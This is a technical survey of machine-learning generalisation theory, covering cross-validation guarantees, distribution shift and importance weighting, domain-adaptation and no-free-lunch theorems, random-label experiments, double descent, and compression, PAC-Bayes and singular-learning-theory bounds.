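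The procedure considers networks with 1, 2, 3 and more hidden units. For each size, it leaves out one example, trains on the rest, records the squared error on the missing example, and does this for every example in turn. It picks the size with the lowest total and trains a network of that size on all n examples. The theorem assumes that:

- the examples are i.i.d., with inputs and outputs inside known limits;
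- the target, which is the average output for each input, meets Barron's condition of limited oscillation, with a known limit;
- the networks have one hidden layer of units whose activation rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and their weights stay within set limits;
- the number of hidden units is at most about √(n/ln n);
- training always finds the weights with the lowest squared error.

Under these assumptions, the expected squared distance between the selected network and the target is at most a constant times √(ln n / n).

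With 10,000 examples, the cap is 32 hidden units if its constant factor is 1, and the procedure trains about 320,000 networks. The rate √(ln n / n) is then about 0.030. With a million examples it is about 0.0037, so a hundred times more data reduces the bound roughly eightfold. The number of inputs does not slow the rate, but it may affect the bound's unspecified constant factor.

The proof has to connect the cross-validation score to the true error, even though the same examples are used for both training and testing. It starts with a lemma that the network trained on all the data never does worse on an example than the network trained without that example. Suppose it did worse on some example. The network trained without that example does at least as well on the remaining examples, because it minimises the error on them. Its total error would therefore be lower than that of the network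 trained on all the data, which is impossible because that network minimises the total error.

It follows that the training error of the selected network is no larger than its cross-validation score, which is no larger than the score of any other size m because the procedure picked the size with the lowest score. The expected score of size m is easy to bound, since each left-out example tests a network trained without it. Apart from noise that no predictor can remove, this expected score consists of an approximation error of order 1/m, from Barron's theorem, and an estimation error of order m ln n / n. The two errors balance when m is about √(n/ln n), which gives the rate in the theorem. Finally, an inequality related to Hoeffding's, which holds for all the networks at once, ensures that a low training error implies a small distance from the target.

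That last step depends on the size of the selected network, which the proof controls by capping the number of hidden units. The cap excludes very large networks in advance, so cross-validation doesn't have to reject them. By the same bounds, using the largest allowed size without cross-validation would give the same rate. The theorem therefore establishes that choosing the size by cross-validation does not worsen the rate, but it doesn't show that cross-validation helps. If the target is itself a small network, one would hope that cross-validation does nearly as well as someone who knows the right size. Modha and Masry listed this as an open problem.

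The assumption about training is also strong, given the hardness result in the previous section, and Modha and Masry acknowledge that practitioners use approximate methods instead. The theorem therefore assumes step 2 of the argument. The cap also keeps the networks far smaller than the dataset. For example, a network with ten inputs and 32 hidden units has 385 parameters for 10,000 examples. The theorem does not cover networks with more parameters than examples, as modern networks often have.

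Modha and Masry also ran simulations with ordinary approximate training. They fitted networks with up to 20 hidden units to 300 noisy points from a fifth-degree polynomial, leaving out 25 points at a time to save computation. Cross-validation selected 8 units, and the resulting curve fit the polynomial fairly well. But the score for 20 units was only marginally worse, though that network matched the polynomial considerably less well. A rival method, which predicts each new batch of points from the earlier ones, had a much clearer minimum at 6 units. Modha and Masry concluded that the rival was more reliable in practice, although its proven rate is slightly worse. This is thin evidence, because they tried each target function on only one dataset.

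### What a good held-out score leaves open

As the discussion of Recht's recipe showed, selection cannot improve the models it selects from. The held-out guarantee is equally valid for good and bad models. For example, the luckiest of 1,000 coin-tossing "classifiers" will score about 51.6% on 10,000 cases from two equally common classes. The union bound gives a margin of 2.3 points here, so that score is consistent with none of them beating chance.

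For the same reason, the guarantee explains little. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, call validation a "post hoc measurement" that gives little insight into why an algorithm generalises. They contrast it with a good theoretical bound, which would predict how learning methods behave under many conditions and could help people design new ones. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* also notes that, for a given validation set, the bound depends only on the error and the number of cases. Two models with equal scores therefore get the same bound, even if one is far simpler.

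Yet the main theorem of Gastpar and colleagues is also a good argument for holding data out. It concerns function classes that can label some set of d inputs in every possible way, and training sets of at most d/2 examples. Any estimate of the risk that uses only the training set and the trained model must then be wrong by roughly 12 percentage points or more for some combinations of training algorithm and distribution. By their calculation, such estimates fail for at least 49% of combinations. Intuitively, the training set looks the same whether or not the model agrees with the true labels of the unseen inputs, and testing the model on fresh examples can show which is the case. Tight estimates from training data alone remain possible under assumptions about the distribution or the algorithm, and Gastpar and colleagues recommend that theorists work on such cases.

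The guarantee also concerns average error, which can hide rare mistakes with terrible consequences. Suppose that an app identifies edible mushrooms, and one photograph in 1,000 shows a deadly species. Network A errs on 2% of the harmless mushrooms and 2% of the deadly ones. Network B errs on 1.8% of the harmless ones and labels every deadly one edible. B's overall error rate is 1.9% and A's is 2.0%, so on 20,000 test photographs we expect about 380 errors from B and 400 from A, and choosing by average error slightly favours B. If we assign a loss of 1 to throwing away a good mushroom and 1,000 to eating a deadly one, A's expected loss is about 40 per 1,000 photographs, and B's is more than 1,000.

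The loss function can in principle include these costs, but Hoeffding's margin grows in proportion to the range of the loss. If the loss ranges from 0 to 1,000 instead of 0 to 1, the same absolute margin requires a million times as many cases.

Measuring the error on deadly mushrooms separately is more practical. The 20,000 test photographs contain only about 20 of them, which is enough to show that network B fails on them but not to certify a good network. Even a network that got all 20 right could, at 95% confidence, miss up to 14% of deadly mushrooms. By Hoeffding's inequality, the developers would need about 18,400 photographs of deadly mushrooms to estimate the miss rate to within one percentage point. At one in 1,000, that means labelling more than 18 million ordinary photographs, unless they specifically look for deadly mushrooms.

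## Theorems on data drawn differently from the training data

Hoeffding's inequality relates a held-out score to the risk on the distribution from which the held-out cases were drawn. If the model is used on cases from another distribution, the conclusions that still hold depend on how the two distributions differ.

### Three kinds of shift

- In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the probability of each answer for a given input does not. A bird identifier trained on photographs from noon will meet more dark pictures at dusk, but the same picture still shows the same bird. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) credits the definition to a paper that Shimodaira published in 2000.
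- In label shift, the answers become more or less common, but the inputs that go with each answer stay the same. During a flu epidemic more patients have flu, but its symptoms are the same as before.
- In concept shift, the right answer for a given input changes. One person wants a newsletter that another regards as spam.

Label shift also changes how likely each label is for a given input. Suppose 5% of a clinic's patients have flu, and a cough affects 80% of patients with flu and 10% of the others. About 30% of coughing patients then have flu. If an epidemic raises the overall share with flu to 30%, the share among coughing patients rises to about 77%.

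### Why the held-out guarantee lapses

In the warehouse with the red stickers, a network that detects fragility and one that detects stickers get the same score on any held-out sample, even if it contains a billion parcels. But the sticker detector misses every fragile parcel in a warehouse without stickers.

No learning method can avoid this problem without further assumptions. Suppose there are two possible answers, all the training and held-out cases come from one region of inputs, and all the cases the network is used on come from another. Imagine two worlds with the same right answers in the first region and opposite answers in the second. The data are the same in both worlds, so any method produces the same network and the same held-out score. For each input in the second region, that network is right in one world and wrong in the other, so its error rates there in the two worlds add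 up to 100%, and at least one of them is 50% or more.

Hoeffding's inequality holds in both worlds, but it bounds only the risk on data drawn from the training distribution. Any conclusion about the second region requires an assumption that rules out one of the worlds.

### Reweighting the held-out cases

Sometimes the held-out error is easy to correct by reweighting each group's error rate. Suppose 90% of the held-out cases belong to group A, where a network errs on 2%, and 10% belong to group B, where it errs on 30%. The held-out error is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%. If the two groups are equally common in use, the error there is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30% = 16%.

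Anyone who knows the new proportions can work this out from the old data. Each case gets a weight equal to its group's share in use divided by that group's share in the held-out set, which is 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for group A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for group B. Among 1,000 held-out cases we expect 18 errors in group A and 30 in group B. The weighted total is 18 × 0.56 + 30 × 5 ≈ 160 errors per 1,000 cases, or 16%.

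Survey statisticians make similar corrections, which they call poststratification. The blog post *Thinking about statistical modeling, overfitting, and generalization error* suggests that when someone fits a model to one dataset and uses it in another setting, modelling the difference between the two may matter more than overfitting.

Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, extended the idea to continuous inputs. They multiply the loss on each left-out example by the ratio

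p_test(x) / p_train(x),

where p_train and p_test are the densities of the input x in training and in use. Then they average as usual. The proof that this works is short. In the expected value of the score, each input counts in proportion to p_train(x). This cancels the denominator of the weight, so what remains is the average loss under p_test. In the leave-one-out version, the expected score is exactly the risk in use of a network trained on one example fewer. The result holds for any loss, any model and any training method, including neural networks. For label shift, the ratio of the answers' frequencies replaces the ratio of the densities.

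Sugiyama and colleagues tested the method on a toy problem, fitting a straight line to a curve using 150 noisy points. The training inputs clustered around 1 and the test inputs around 2. The researchers used cross-validation to choose how strongly to weight the training points when fitting the line. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average squared error was 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation, 0.077 with the weighted version, and 0.069 with the best possible choices.

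The gains on real data were much smaller. The data were 14 sets of brain signals from five people, who controlled a computer by preparing to move a hand or foot. Weighted cross-validation beat ordinary cross-validation on three of the datasets, by at most 1.3 percentage points, and tied on the other 11. The researchers had to estimate the densities, which was feasible because each input consisted of only two to six numbers, but would be far harder for photographs.

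Universal approximation matters here because, if the class of models contains the true function, unweighted training can find it under covariate shift too, at least where there are training data. *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* mentions critics who conclude that a complex enough model settles the problem. It replies that overly complex models vary too much from sample to sample, so practitioners still need cross-validation to choose among models, and the unweighted cross-validation score is heavily biased. Very large modern networks often predict well, which weakens the objection to complex models, but the objection about biased cross-validation still stands.

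Weighting also makes the estimate noisier. In the two-group example, the standard error with 1,000 held-out cases rises from about 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points. Restoring the original precision would take about 16 times as many cases.

If group B makes up only one in 10,000 held-out cases, the method becomes useless at this sample size. Each case from B then has a weight of 5,000, but a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none. In that event the estimate is about 1%, because it includes only cases from A, which have a weight of about 0.5. If the sample contains one case from B and the network gets it wrong, the estimate jumps to about 501%. The estimates still average 16% over many samples, but any single estimate is far from that figure.

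If group B is absent altogether, the formula always gives an average error of about 1%, as if the network made no errors on B, although the true average could be anywhere from 1% to 51%. Reweighting by inputs therefore works only if every input that can occur in use can also occur in the held-out data. Sugiyama and colleagues describe their setting as "weak" extrapolation, meaning prediction where training samples are few but not absent. The labelling rule must also be the same in the held-out data and in use, a condition that Mohri lists in lecture slides on domain adaptation.

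### A bound on the error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, allow the labelling rule to change as well. They call the training distribution and its labelling rule the source domain, and those met in use the target domain. For every classifier h in a class H, they prove that

target error of h ≤ source error of h + D + λ.

The first term is the ordinary risk, which can be estimated from labelled held-out source data. D is the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between the share of source inputs on which the two disagree and the share of target inputs on which they disagree. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H achieves.

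The proof compares h with the classifier h* that achieves this lowest sum.

1. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the share of target inputs on which h and h* disagree.
2. That share is at most D larger than the share of source inputs on which they disagree.
3. They can disagree on a source input only if one of them is wrong there, so the source share is at most the source error of h plus the source error of h*.

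Adding these up gives the bound, since the two errors of h* sum to λ.

D can be estimated from unlabelled inputs alone, by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better the classifier does, the larger the divergence. Finding the best such classifier is usually intractable, so Ben-David and colleagues approximate it. But λ includes an error on the target domain, which nobody can estimate without labelled target data.

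Suppose, for example, that a spam filter has a source error of 3%. A new user receives exactly the same mix of mail as the old users, but wants the newsletters, 20% of all mail, that the old users regarded as spam. D is zero because the unlabelled mail is identical, so every measurement available without the new user's labels looks excellent. But any filter misclassifies each newsletter for either the old users or the new one, so λ is at least 20%. If the old filter caught all the newsletters, its error for the new user is 23%.

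Ben-David and colleagues expect λ to be small in many applications, for instance because people mostly agree on what spam is. This assumption is often reasonable, but it can't be checked with the source data. If the new user marks a few messages by hand, training can combine these with the old data, and the paper derives how much weight to give each.

For large networks, D is a problem too. If H is flexible enough to contain two networks that agree throughout the source domain and disagree throughout the target domain, D is 1 and the bound doesn't limit the error. Estimating D from samples also adds a term that depends on the VC dimension, a standard measure of the richness of a class. With a VC dimension of only 1,000 and a million unlabelled inputs from each domain, that term is about 0.68 at 95% confidence.

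A bound this loose doesn't prove that adaptation will fail, but other theorems show that adaptation can be hard. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, prove that even under very strong assumptions about how the two domains are related, the number of samples required can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. They also give cases where most of those samples can be unlabelled target inputs, which are often cheap to collect. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examine which assumptions about how the domains are related allow adaptation to succeed.

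### No free lunch

The most famous impossibility results in this area are David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems from the 1990s, which concern inputs that did not occur in the training set. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with oatmeal. A bowl can be hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose someone has tasted six of them. Each of the other two may be tasty or bad, which gives four possible cases. Whatever a learning algorithm predicts for these two kinds, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases, and neither right in one. Averaged over the four cases, every algorithm errs half the time. Wolpert proved the general version, in which the average is taken over all possible target functions.

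Using cross-validation does not improve this average. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, imagines two scientists with the same candidate algorithms. One chooses the candidate with the lowest cross-validation error, and the other chooses the candidate with the highest ("anti-cross-validation"). Each scientist's procedure turns training data into predictions, so it is a learning algorithm and the theorem applies to it. The two procedures therefore do equally well when averaged over all target functions.

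The usual reply is that the world is not a uniform draw from all functions. If it were, the answer for each unseen input would be random, and no number of examples would help predict it. Wolpert agrees that the real distribution need not be uniform and says he uses the uniform one as a mathematical tool. But he points out that non-uniformity alone does not favour cross-validation, because just as many non-uniform distributions favour its opposite. In his view, the preference for cross-validation rests on an assumption about the world that no scientist disputes but nobody has managed to formalise. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert needs to justify giving all possibilities equal weight and has not done so.

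They also give a guarantee for cross-validation. If we train m candidates on half of n i.i.d. examples and select the one with the fewest errors on the other half, its expected risk exceeds that of the best candidate by at most √(ln m / n), whatever the target function. For ten candidates and 10,000 examples, this bound is 1.5 percentage points. Anti-cross-validation selects from the same candidates, so on average over samples it can't beat cross-validation by more than this bound, but it can do much worse.

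The two results are compatible. For the vast majority of target functions, all the candidates err about half the time, so it hardly matters which one a scientist selects. Anti-cross-validation wins on many target functions, but by tiny margins. The guarantee is about error on all inputs, while Wolpert measures error only on unseen ones. But with 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations equally likely, and up to a million examples, the two expected error rates differ by less than about one in a million.

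Wolpert also objects that the guarantee fixes the target function and averages over datasets, whereas a scientist knows the dataset and not the function. Converting the guarantee into one for a known dataset requires a prior distribution over functions. This objection belongs to an old dispute between Bayesian and other statisticians, and it applies equally to Hoeffding's inequality. Those who accept ordinary confidence intervals have little reason to reject cross-validation on this ground.

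The no-free-lunch theorems therefore damage step 3 of the argument less than their reputation suggests. Even in Wolpert's uniform world, i.i.d. held-out data would correctly show that every model errs about half the time on new inputs. The theorems are a stronger objection to the idea that selection alone produces generalisation. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald emphasise, every method that works from data alone fails in some situation where another would succeed, so the candidates must already have a suitable inductive bias. Their guarantee also requires i.i.d. data, so it does not apply once the distribution shifts.

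### Nickel's theorem on passively collected data

In *No free delivery service*, Nickel (2024) asks when a test can be informative, even if the world is favourable to learning. His main example is a recommender system, which predicts how each user would rate each film. A possible world is a complete table of ratings that fits both the observed ratings and some assumption about their structure. Nickel calls a setting test-valid, for a margin ε and a failure probability δ, if there is at least one model whose estimated risk lies within ε of its true risk with probability at least 1 − δ over the possible worlds, and invalid otherwise.

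The structural assumption is that the table has low rank, which gives it plenty of regularity to learn. With rank 2, for example, each rating might equal the user's taste for humour times the film's humour, plus the user's taste for action times the film's action.

The trouble arises because users choose what to watch and the system chooses what to show them, so a few users and films have a great many ratings while most have few. If the rank is 50 and a user has rated 20 films, there are only 20 equations for that user's 50 tastes, even if we know all the films' traits exactly. Infinitely many sets of tastes fit those equations, and they imply different ratings for other films. Nickel proves a necessary condition for estimating the true risk when the remaining worlds are equally probable and the target is all pairs of users and films. Every user and film must belong to a group in which each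 member has at least as many ratings within the group as the rank. Otherwise, the probability that an estimate falls within any fixed margin of the true risk is zero.

Reweighting cannot help, because the missing information is not in the data. In a distribution modelled on a dataset of book ratings, 100% of users have enough ratings at rank 8, 59% at rank 10, 11% at rank 20 and 0.2% at rank 100. These shares are upper limits, since having enough ratings is necessary but may not be sufficient.

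Nickel also ran an experiment on MovieLens 100k, a standard dataset of film ratings. He constructed 100 tables of rank 50 that all fit the observed ratings almost perfectly. Across pairs of these tables, the median difference in the unobserved ratings ranged from 23% to 49% of the rating scale. Validity would also vary between groups of users. At rank 60, it would hold for 67% of technicians but only 14% of homemakers.

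The experiment shows how far apart the possible worlds can be, but it probably exaggerates how far apart typical ones are, because Nickel's procedure rewarded each new table for differing from the earlier ones. The theorem has a similar weakness. It treats all worlds that fit the data as equally likely and puts no limits on the ratings, so a single user with too few ratings is enough to make the whole system invalid. If ratings ran from one to five stars, one user among a million could hardly affect the average error. Nickel sketches an extension to bounded ratings, but avoids stronger assumptions for the good reason that a test that is valid only under some assumption cannot confirm that assumption without circularity.

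He argues that the result extends to language models that answer questions about facts, since people write far more about some subjects than others. Each fact links a subject, a relation and an object, and the proof for facts covers only a special case that reduces to a table.

Collecting more data in the same way would be impractical. In one of Nickel's examples, with ten million items, it takes at least 2 × 10²¹ observations on average to see a randomly chosen item even once. He also considers small benchmarks inadequate, because more than 9.9 million of those items would have fewer than 100 observations each. But researchers can measure average error without observing each item that often. If they could pick about 18,400 pairs of users and films at random and persuade the users to watch and rate the films, Hoeffding's inequality would give a finished recommender's average error to within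 1% of the rating scale, with 95% confidence, regardless of the rank. Nickel accepts that guarantee for random samples from the target distribution. Such a sample is hard to obtain, since people seldom watch films that a researcher has picked for them at random.

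## Experiments and theories on why trained networks generalise

A held-out test can show that a network predicts well, but not why. An experiment ruled out the usual form of the explanation that most theorists expected in the mid-2010s. They expected that networks, as trained in practice, are in some sense too simple to memorise their data.

### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as dogs and airplanes. They replaced every training label with a random one, so that a dog might now count as an airplane, and trained ordinary networks without changing any settings. The only way to fit such labels is to memorise them. One network with about 1.6 million parameters, trained without regularisation, gave these results:

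| Training labels | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

Guessing would score 10%. Memorising took only a small constant factor longer than ordinary training. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks had evidently learned the pattern in the remaining true labels while memorising the random ones.

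Hornik and colleagues had already proved in 1989 that a large enough network can fit any labels. The new result was that ordinary training easily finds such networks.

This undermined the main tool of learning theory, uniform convergence, which bounds the gap between training error and risk for all functions in a class at once. The bound gets weaker as the class gets richer. One measure of richness, Rademacher complexity, is how well the best function in the class can match random labels on the training inputs. For networks like these, it is close to its maximum, so the bound allows any error up to 100%.

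The same architecture and algorithm produced both networks in the table, so even if training reaches only a small, simple part of the class, that part includes networks that memorise. The generalisation gap was 90 percentage points with random labels and 14 with true ones. Any valid bound that ignores the labels must be at least 90 points, so it can't explain why the gap was only 14 points with true labels.

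The old explanation still fails when regularisation is taken into account. With true labels, random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights raised test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, a useful gain, but the network achieved most of its accuracy without them. Recht, a co-author, later based his recipe for choosing models on networks that fit the training set perfectly.

### Bounds that depend on the trained network

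Theorists responded with generalisation bounds that use properties of the trained network, such as the size of its weights. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested several of these bounds on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. When the networks were updated on one example at a time, a tenfold increase in training data reduced test error by about 63%, but the bounds rose nearly fivefold. The problem was less severe with larger batches, but a bound that can rise as data is added is a poor explanation of why test error falls.

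They also proved that the problem can lie in uniform convergence itself. Their example is a linear classifier whose inputs have a faint signal, which gives away the class, and a great many dimensions of pure noise. Suppose there are 100 training examples and a million noise dimensions, and training takes one step. With a suitable signal strength, the score for the correct class works out as follows:

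- On a new example, the signal contributes 0.5 and the noise only about ±0.01, because the new noise is unrelated to the old. The classifier is right.
- On a training example, the memorised noise adds 1, for a total of 1.5. The classifier is right again.
- On a training example with its noise reversed, the memorised noise subtracts 1, which leaves −0.5. The classifier is wrong.

The reversed training set is exactly as probable as the original because the noise is symmetric. A uniform bound must hold on typical samples for every classifier that training might produce, so it must also cover this classifier on the reversed set. The classifier's true error is nearly zero and its error on the reversed set is 100%, which means the bound must be close to 100%. This is true even if the class contains only classifiers that training actually produces and that all predict almost perfectly.

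Nagarajan and Kolter saw the same effect in a network with 100,000 hidden units that had to tell apart points on two spheres, one slightly larger than the other. *The other paper that killed deep learning theory*, an essay from April 2026, describes the learned boundary as bulging around each training point and averaging out elsewhere. When Nagarajan and Kolter moved the training points to the opposite sphere and swapped their labels, the network scored 0% on them, although it did well on new points.

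These are constructed cases, and Nagarajan and Kolter state that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularisation. But their result shows that even a very careful description of what training selects would not always make uniform convergence work.

### Double descent and benign overfitting in a linear model

On the classical view, test error falls and then rises as models grow. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to double descent, in which test error falls again once models grow past the size needed to fit the training data exactly. A related effect, benign overfitting, occurs when a model fits even the errors in its training labels and still predicts well on new data.

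Neither effect requires a neural network. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reproduces double descent with a linear model in which every input is the target plus independent noise. Let the target and the noise each have variance 1, and let there be 20 training examples. The model minimises squared error, and when many sets of weights fit exactly, it takes the one with the smallest sum of squares. Gradient descent starting from zero does the same. For d inputs, with d at most 18, the expected squared error on new cases is 19/((d + 1)(19 − d)). Beyond 21 inputs it can be approximated:

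| Inputs | 1 | 9 | 18 | 25 | 40 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected error | 0.53 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

With 18 inputs, the model is no better than always guessing zero. It has almost as many weights as examples, and it can fit the chance variation in those examples only by using large weights whose effects partly cancel, which they no longer do on new cases. With 200 inputs, infinitely many solutions fit the examples exactly. The one with the smallest weights spreads them across all the inputs, so the noise in the inputs averages out. Some of the improvement comes from the information in the extra inputs.

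If we add errors with variance 0.25 to the 20 training targets and let the model fit them exactly, the error on new cases rises by about 1.3 with 25 inputs but by only about 0.04 with 200. The second case is an example of benign overfitting. Peter Bartlett and colleagues describe such solutions as the sum of a simple part, which is useful for prediction, and a "spiky" part, which fits the noise and does little harm.

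Statisticians had older examples of methods that memorise their training data and still predict well. *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024), a statistician's online notebook, notes that the nearest-neighbour method, which copies the label of the most similar training case, memorises its data. Yet with enough data and some smoothness, its expected error on new cases is at most twice the lowest possible. The statistician sees no contradiction with anything theorists have proved, but does not "feel altogether easy about how to fit the parts together".

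### A preference for simple functions

The most popular explanation of why neural networks generalise is that training tends to find simple functions among all those that fit the data. Some researchers attribute this to the training algorithm. Others say that far more parameter settings produce simple functions than complicated ones, so almost any search would find a simple one first.

If the second group is right, picking parameters at random until a network happens to fit should work about as well as training. Wilson cites a 2022 experiment in which this "guess and check" method generalised competitively with ordinary training. He also cites work in which gradient descent on the whole training set at once did nearly as well as the usual method, which uses random batches. The randomness of ordinary training seems helpful but not essential. But guessing is too slow for large tasks, so this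 direct evidence is limited to small ones.

Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function, is a common measure of simplicity. But Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that calling a function simple does not explain why it predicts well. The classical theorems connect generalisation to the richness of a whole class of functions, and Sterkenburg et al. know of no comparable theorem for single functions. Simplicity also depends on the language of description. The curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, yet they can separate arbitrarily large sets of points in every possible way.

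On their account, "simple functions predict well" is an assumption about the data that may hold in some fields and not in others. They cite work by Damien Teney and colleagues, who found the bias of ReLU networks close to ideal for classifying images but inadequate for some other tasks, such as learning from tables. This objection seems right as far as it goes, since the no-free-lunch theorems already imply that no preference can be good for every problem. A full explanation therefore has to cover the problems as well as the networks.

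### Bounds based on compressed size

One family of theorems turns a preference for simplicity into a guarantee. Before seeing the data, assign each function h a weight P(h), so that the weights add up to at most 1. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

risk ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)],

where n is the number of i.i.d. training examples and errors range from 0 to 1. This is the countable-hypothesis bound. The proof is a weighted version of the union bound, in which each function has a failure probability of at most δ × P(h). As *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) points out, equal weights would give back the ordinary bound for a finite class.

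The weights P(h) can be set from file sizes. A network whose compressed file has C bits gets a weight of roughly 2^(−C), so ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69 × C. With 50,000 training images and 95% confidence, a network that fits them all and compresses to 10,000 bits has a risk of at most about 26%. If the labels are random, 50,000 of them from ten classes contain about 166,000 bits of information, and the file of a network that reproduces them can hardly be smaller. The bound is then above 100% and guarantees nothing.

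PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the 1990s, extend this to a distribution over networks. They replace ln(1/P(h)) with the divergence of that distribution from the prior P. The bound is tighter when many nearby parameter settings work equally well, because no single setting has to be specified exactly.

For years such bounds were vacuous for realistic networks, i.e. they allowed errors no better than guessing, but this has changed. Wilson reports a bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 error of a model with millions of parameters, at 95% confidence. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, with up to nearly a billion parameters. They found that larger models were more compressible and had better bounds, but the compression was so severe that the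 models wrote poor text. Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, extended the bounds to LLaMA2-70B, with 70 billion parameters, and to models that write well. They counted individual tokens, which need not be independent, as data points, whereas the earlier work had counted whole documents.

According to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), the best generalisation bounds are still significantly weaker than estimates from a train/test split.

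Sterkenburg and colleagues add that the bounds are tight only if compressible networks fit the data, which is again an assumption about the problem. The guarantee still holds, because anyone can train a network, compress it and check. But the explanation is limited, because the file size is only known after training. Complexity measures in general have also been poor predictors of generalisation. *Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?* describes a comparison in which many of the measures from published bounds were negatively correlated with the generalisation gap.

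### Singular learning theory

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which starts from the fact that many changes to a network's parameters leave its function unchanged. For example, doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it has no effect. The theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner, which begins with a probability distribution over parameters and updates it on the data. Regions of parameter space with many such redundancies contain a larger volume of parameters that fit almost as well as the best ones, and with enough data these regions dominate the updated distribution.

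The learning coefficient, λ, measures a model's effective number of parameters. It is half the number of parameters in a model without redundancies, and can be far lower in a network. For n examples, the theory predicts that the expected log loss will be about λ/n above the minimum, whereas the bounds above only give an upper limit on error. With a million parameters and a million examples, λ/n is 0.5 if there are no redundancies and 0.005 if λ is 5,000.

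*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* argues that the theory nevertheless fails to explain generalisation, because a highly redundant region need not encode a simple function. Its example is a model that learns polynomials, where the coefficient of each higher power is a product of more parameters. The extra redundancy is supposed to favour needlessly complicated curves. A commenter was unsure that the example works as described, but granted that similar ones exist. He or she replied that λ measures how complex a function is for a particular model, not in absolute terms. The commenter thereby concedes a good deal, because if λ depends on the model, we still need to find out why it is low for the functions that real tasks require.

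It is also unsettled whether the prediction applies to real networks. In the discussion under *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a defender of the theory points to worked examples in Watanabe's textbooks where it is accurate for moderate amounts of data. A critic expects the terms the theory neglects to matter more when parameters far outnumber training examples. Even the defender says the theory shows that very large Bayesian models need not generalise poorly, which is weaker than showing why networks trained by gradient descent generalise well.

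### What theory has delivered

Wilson holds that none of this required new foundations. Zhang and colleagues had written that no one had yet found a precise measure by which such enormous models are simple, and he answers that compressed size is one. He recommends combining a very flexible class of functions with a soft preference for simple ones, without ruling out the others. A polynomial of degree 150 behaves this way if the penalty on its coefficients rises with the power. It fits data on a straight line with a straight line, but can still fit pure noise.

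*The other paper that killed deep learning theory* is much more pessimistic. It treats Nagarajan and Kolter's results as the final defeat of attempts to explain generalisation by classical bounds, and says the field still lacks a replacement. A reader replied that Wilson's paper was convincing on the subject.

Wilson and the essay disagree less than they seem to. Wilson is right that double descent and benign overfitting also occur outside neural networks, and that some old bounds distinguish true labels from random ones. But the essay correctly points out that nobody has used the architecture, the training algorithm and a description of the data to derive how well a large network will predict. Wilson calls it an open question why larger models seem to have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions. He also says that neural networks remain distinctive in learning their own measure of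 similarity. For example, a network can learn to treat two photographs of faces turned at the same angle as similar even if their pixels differ.

*Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory*, written by the essay's author within days, softens the essay's criticism because of work on very wide networks. In one limit of infinite width, a network's internal features hardly change during training, so it learns like a linear model. In another, the features do change. Greg Yang extended this second approach to deep networks and derived a rule, known as μP, for scaling initial weights and learning rates with width. Engineers can use it to tune these settings on a small network and carry them over to a large one. The post describes this as perhaps the clearest application of modern theory, but adds that it doesn't address the puzzles from 2016 and 2019.

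Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue more optimistically in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a theory is already emerging. A commenter on *Quick paper review*, which discusses their article, called the existing theory impressive but took its weak connection to the largest language models as a sign that theorists should study the data more. This fits the objection of Sterkenburg and colleagues that an account of the match between networks and data is missing.

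### A theorem on path regularisation

Mathematicians continue to prove stronger bounds under explicit assumptions. Yu (2025), in *Path Regularization*, considers networks of any depth trained with a penalty on their paths. A path runs from an input through one unit in each layer to the output. The basic penalty multiplies the weights along each path and sums the absolute values of these products. The rescaling of ReLU weights described above would change the usual penalty on large weights but not this one.

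Yu's bound covers both approximation and estimation error, holds for networks of finite size, and does not require a bounded loss. It also shows double descent as networks grow. For ReLU networks and squared error, Yu proves that the bound is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

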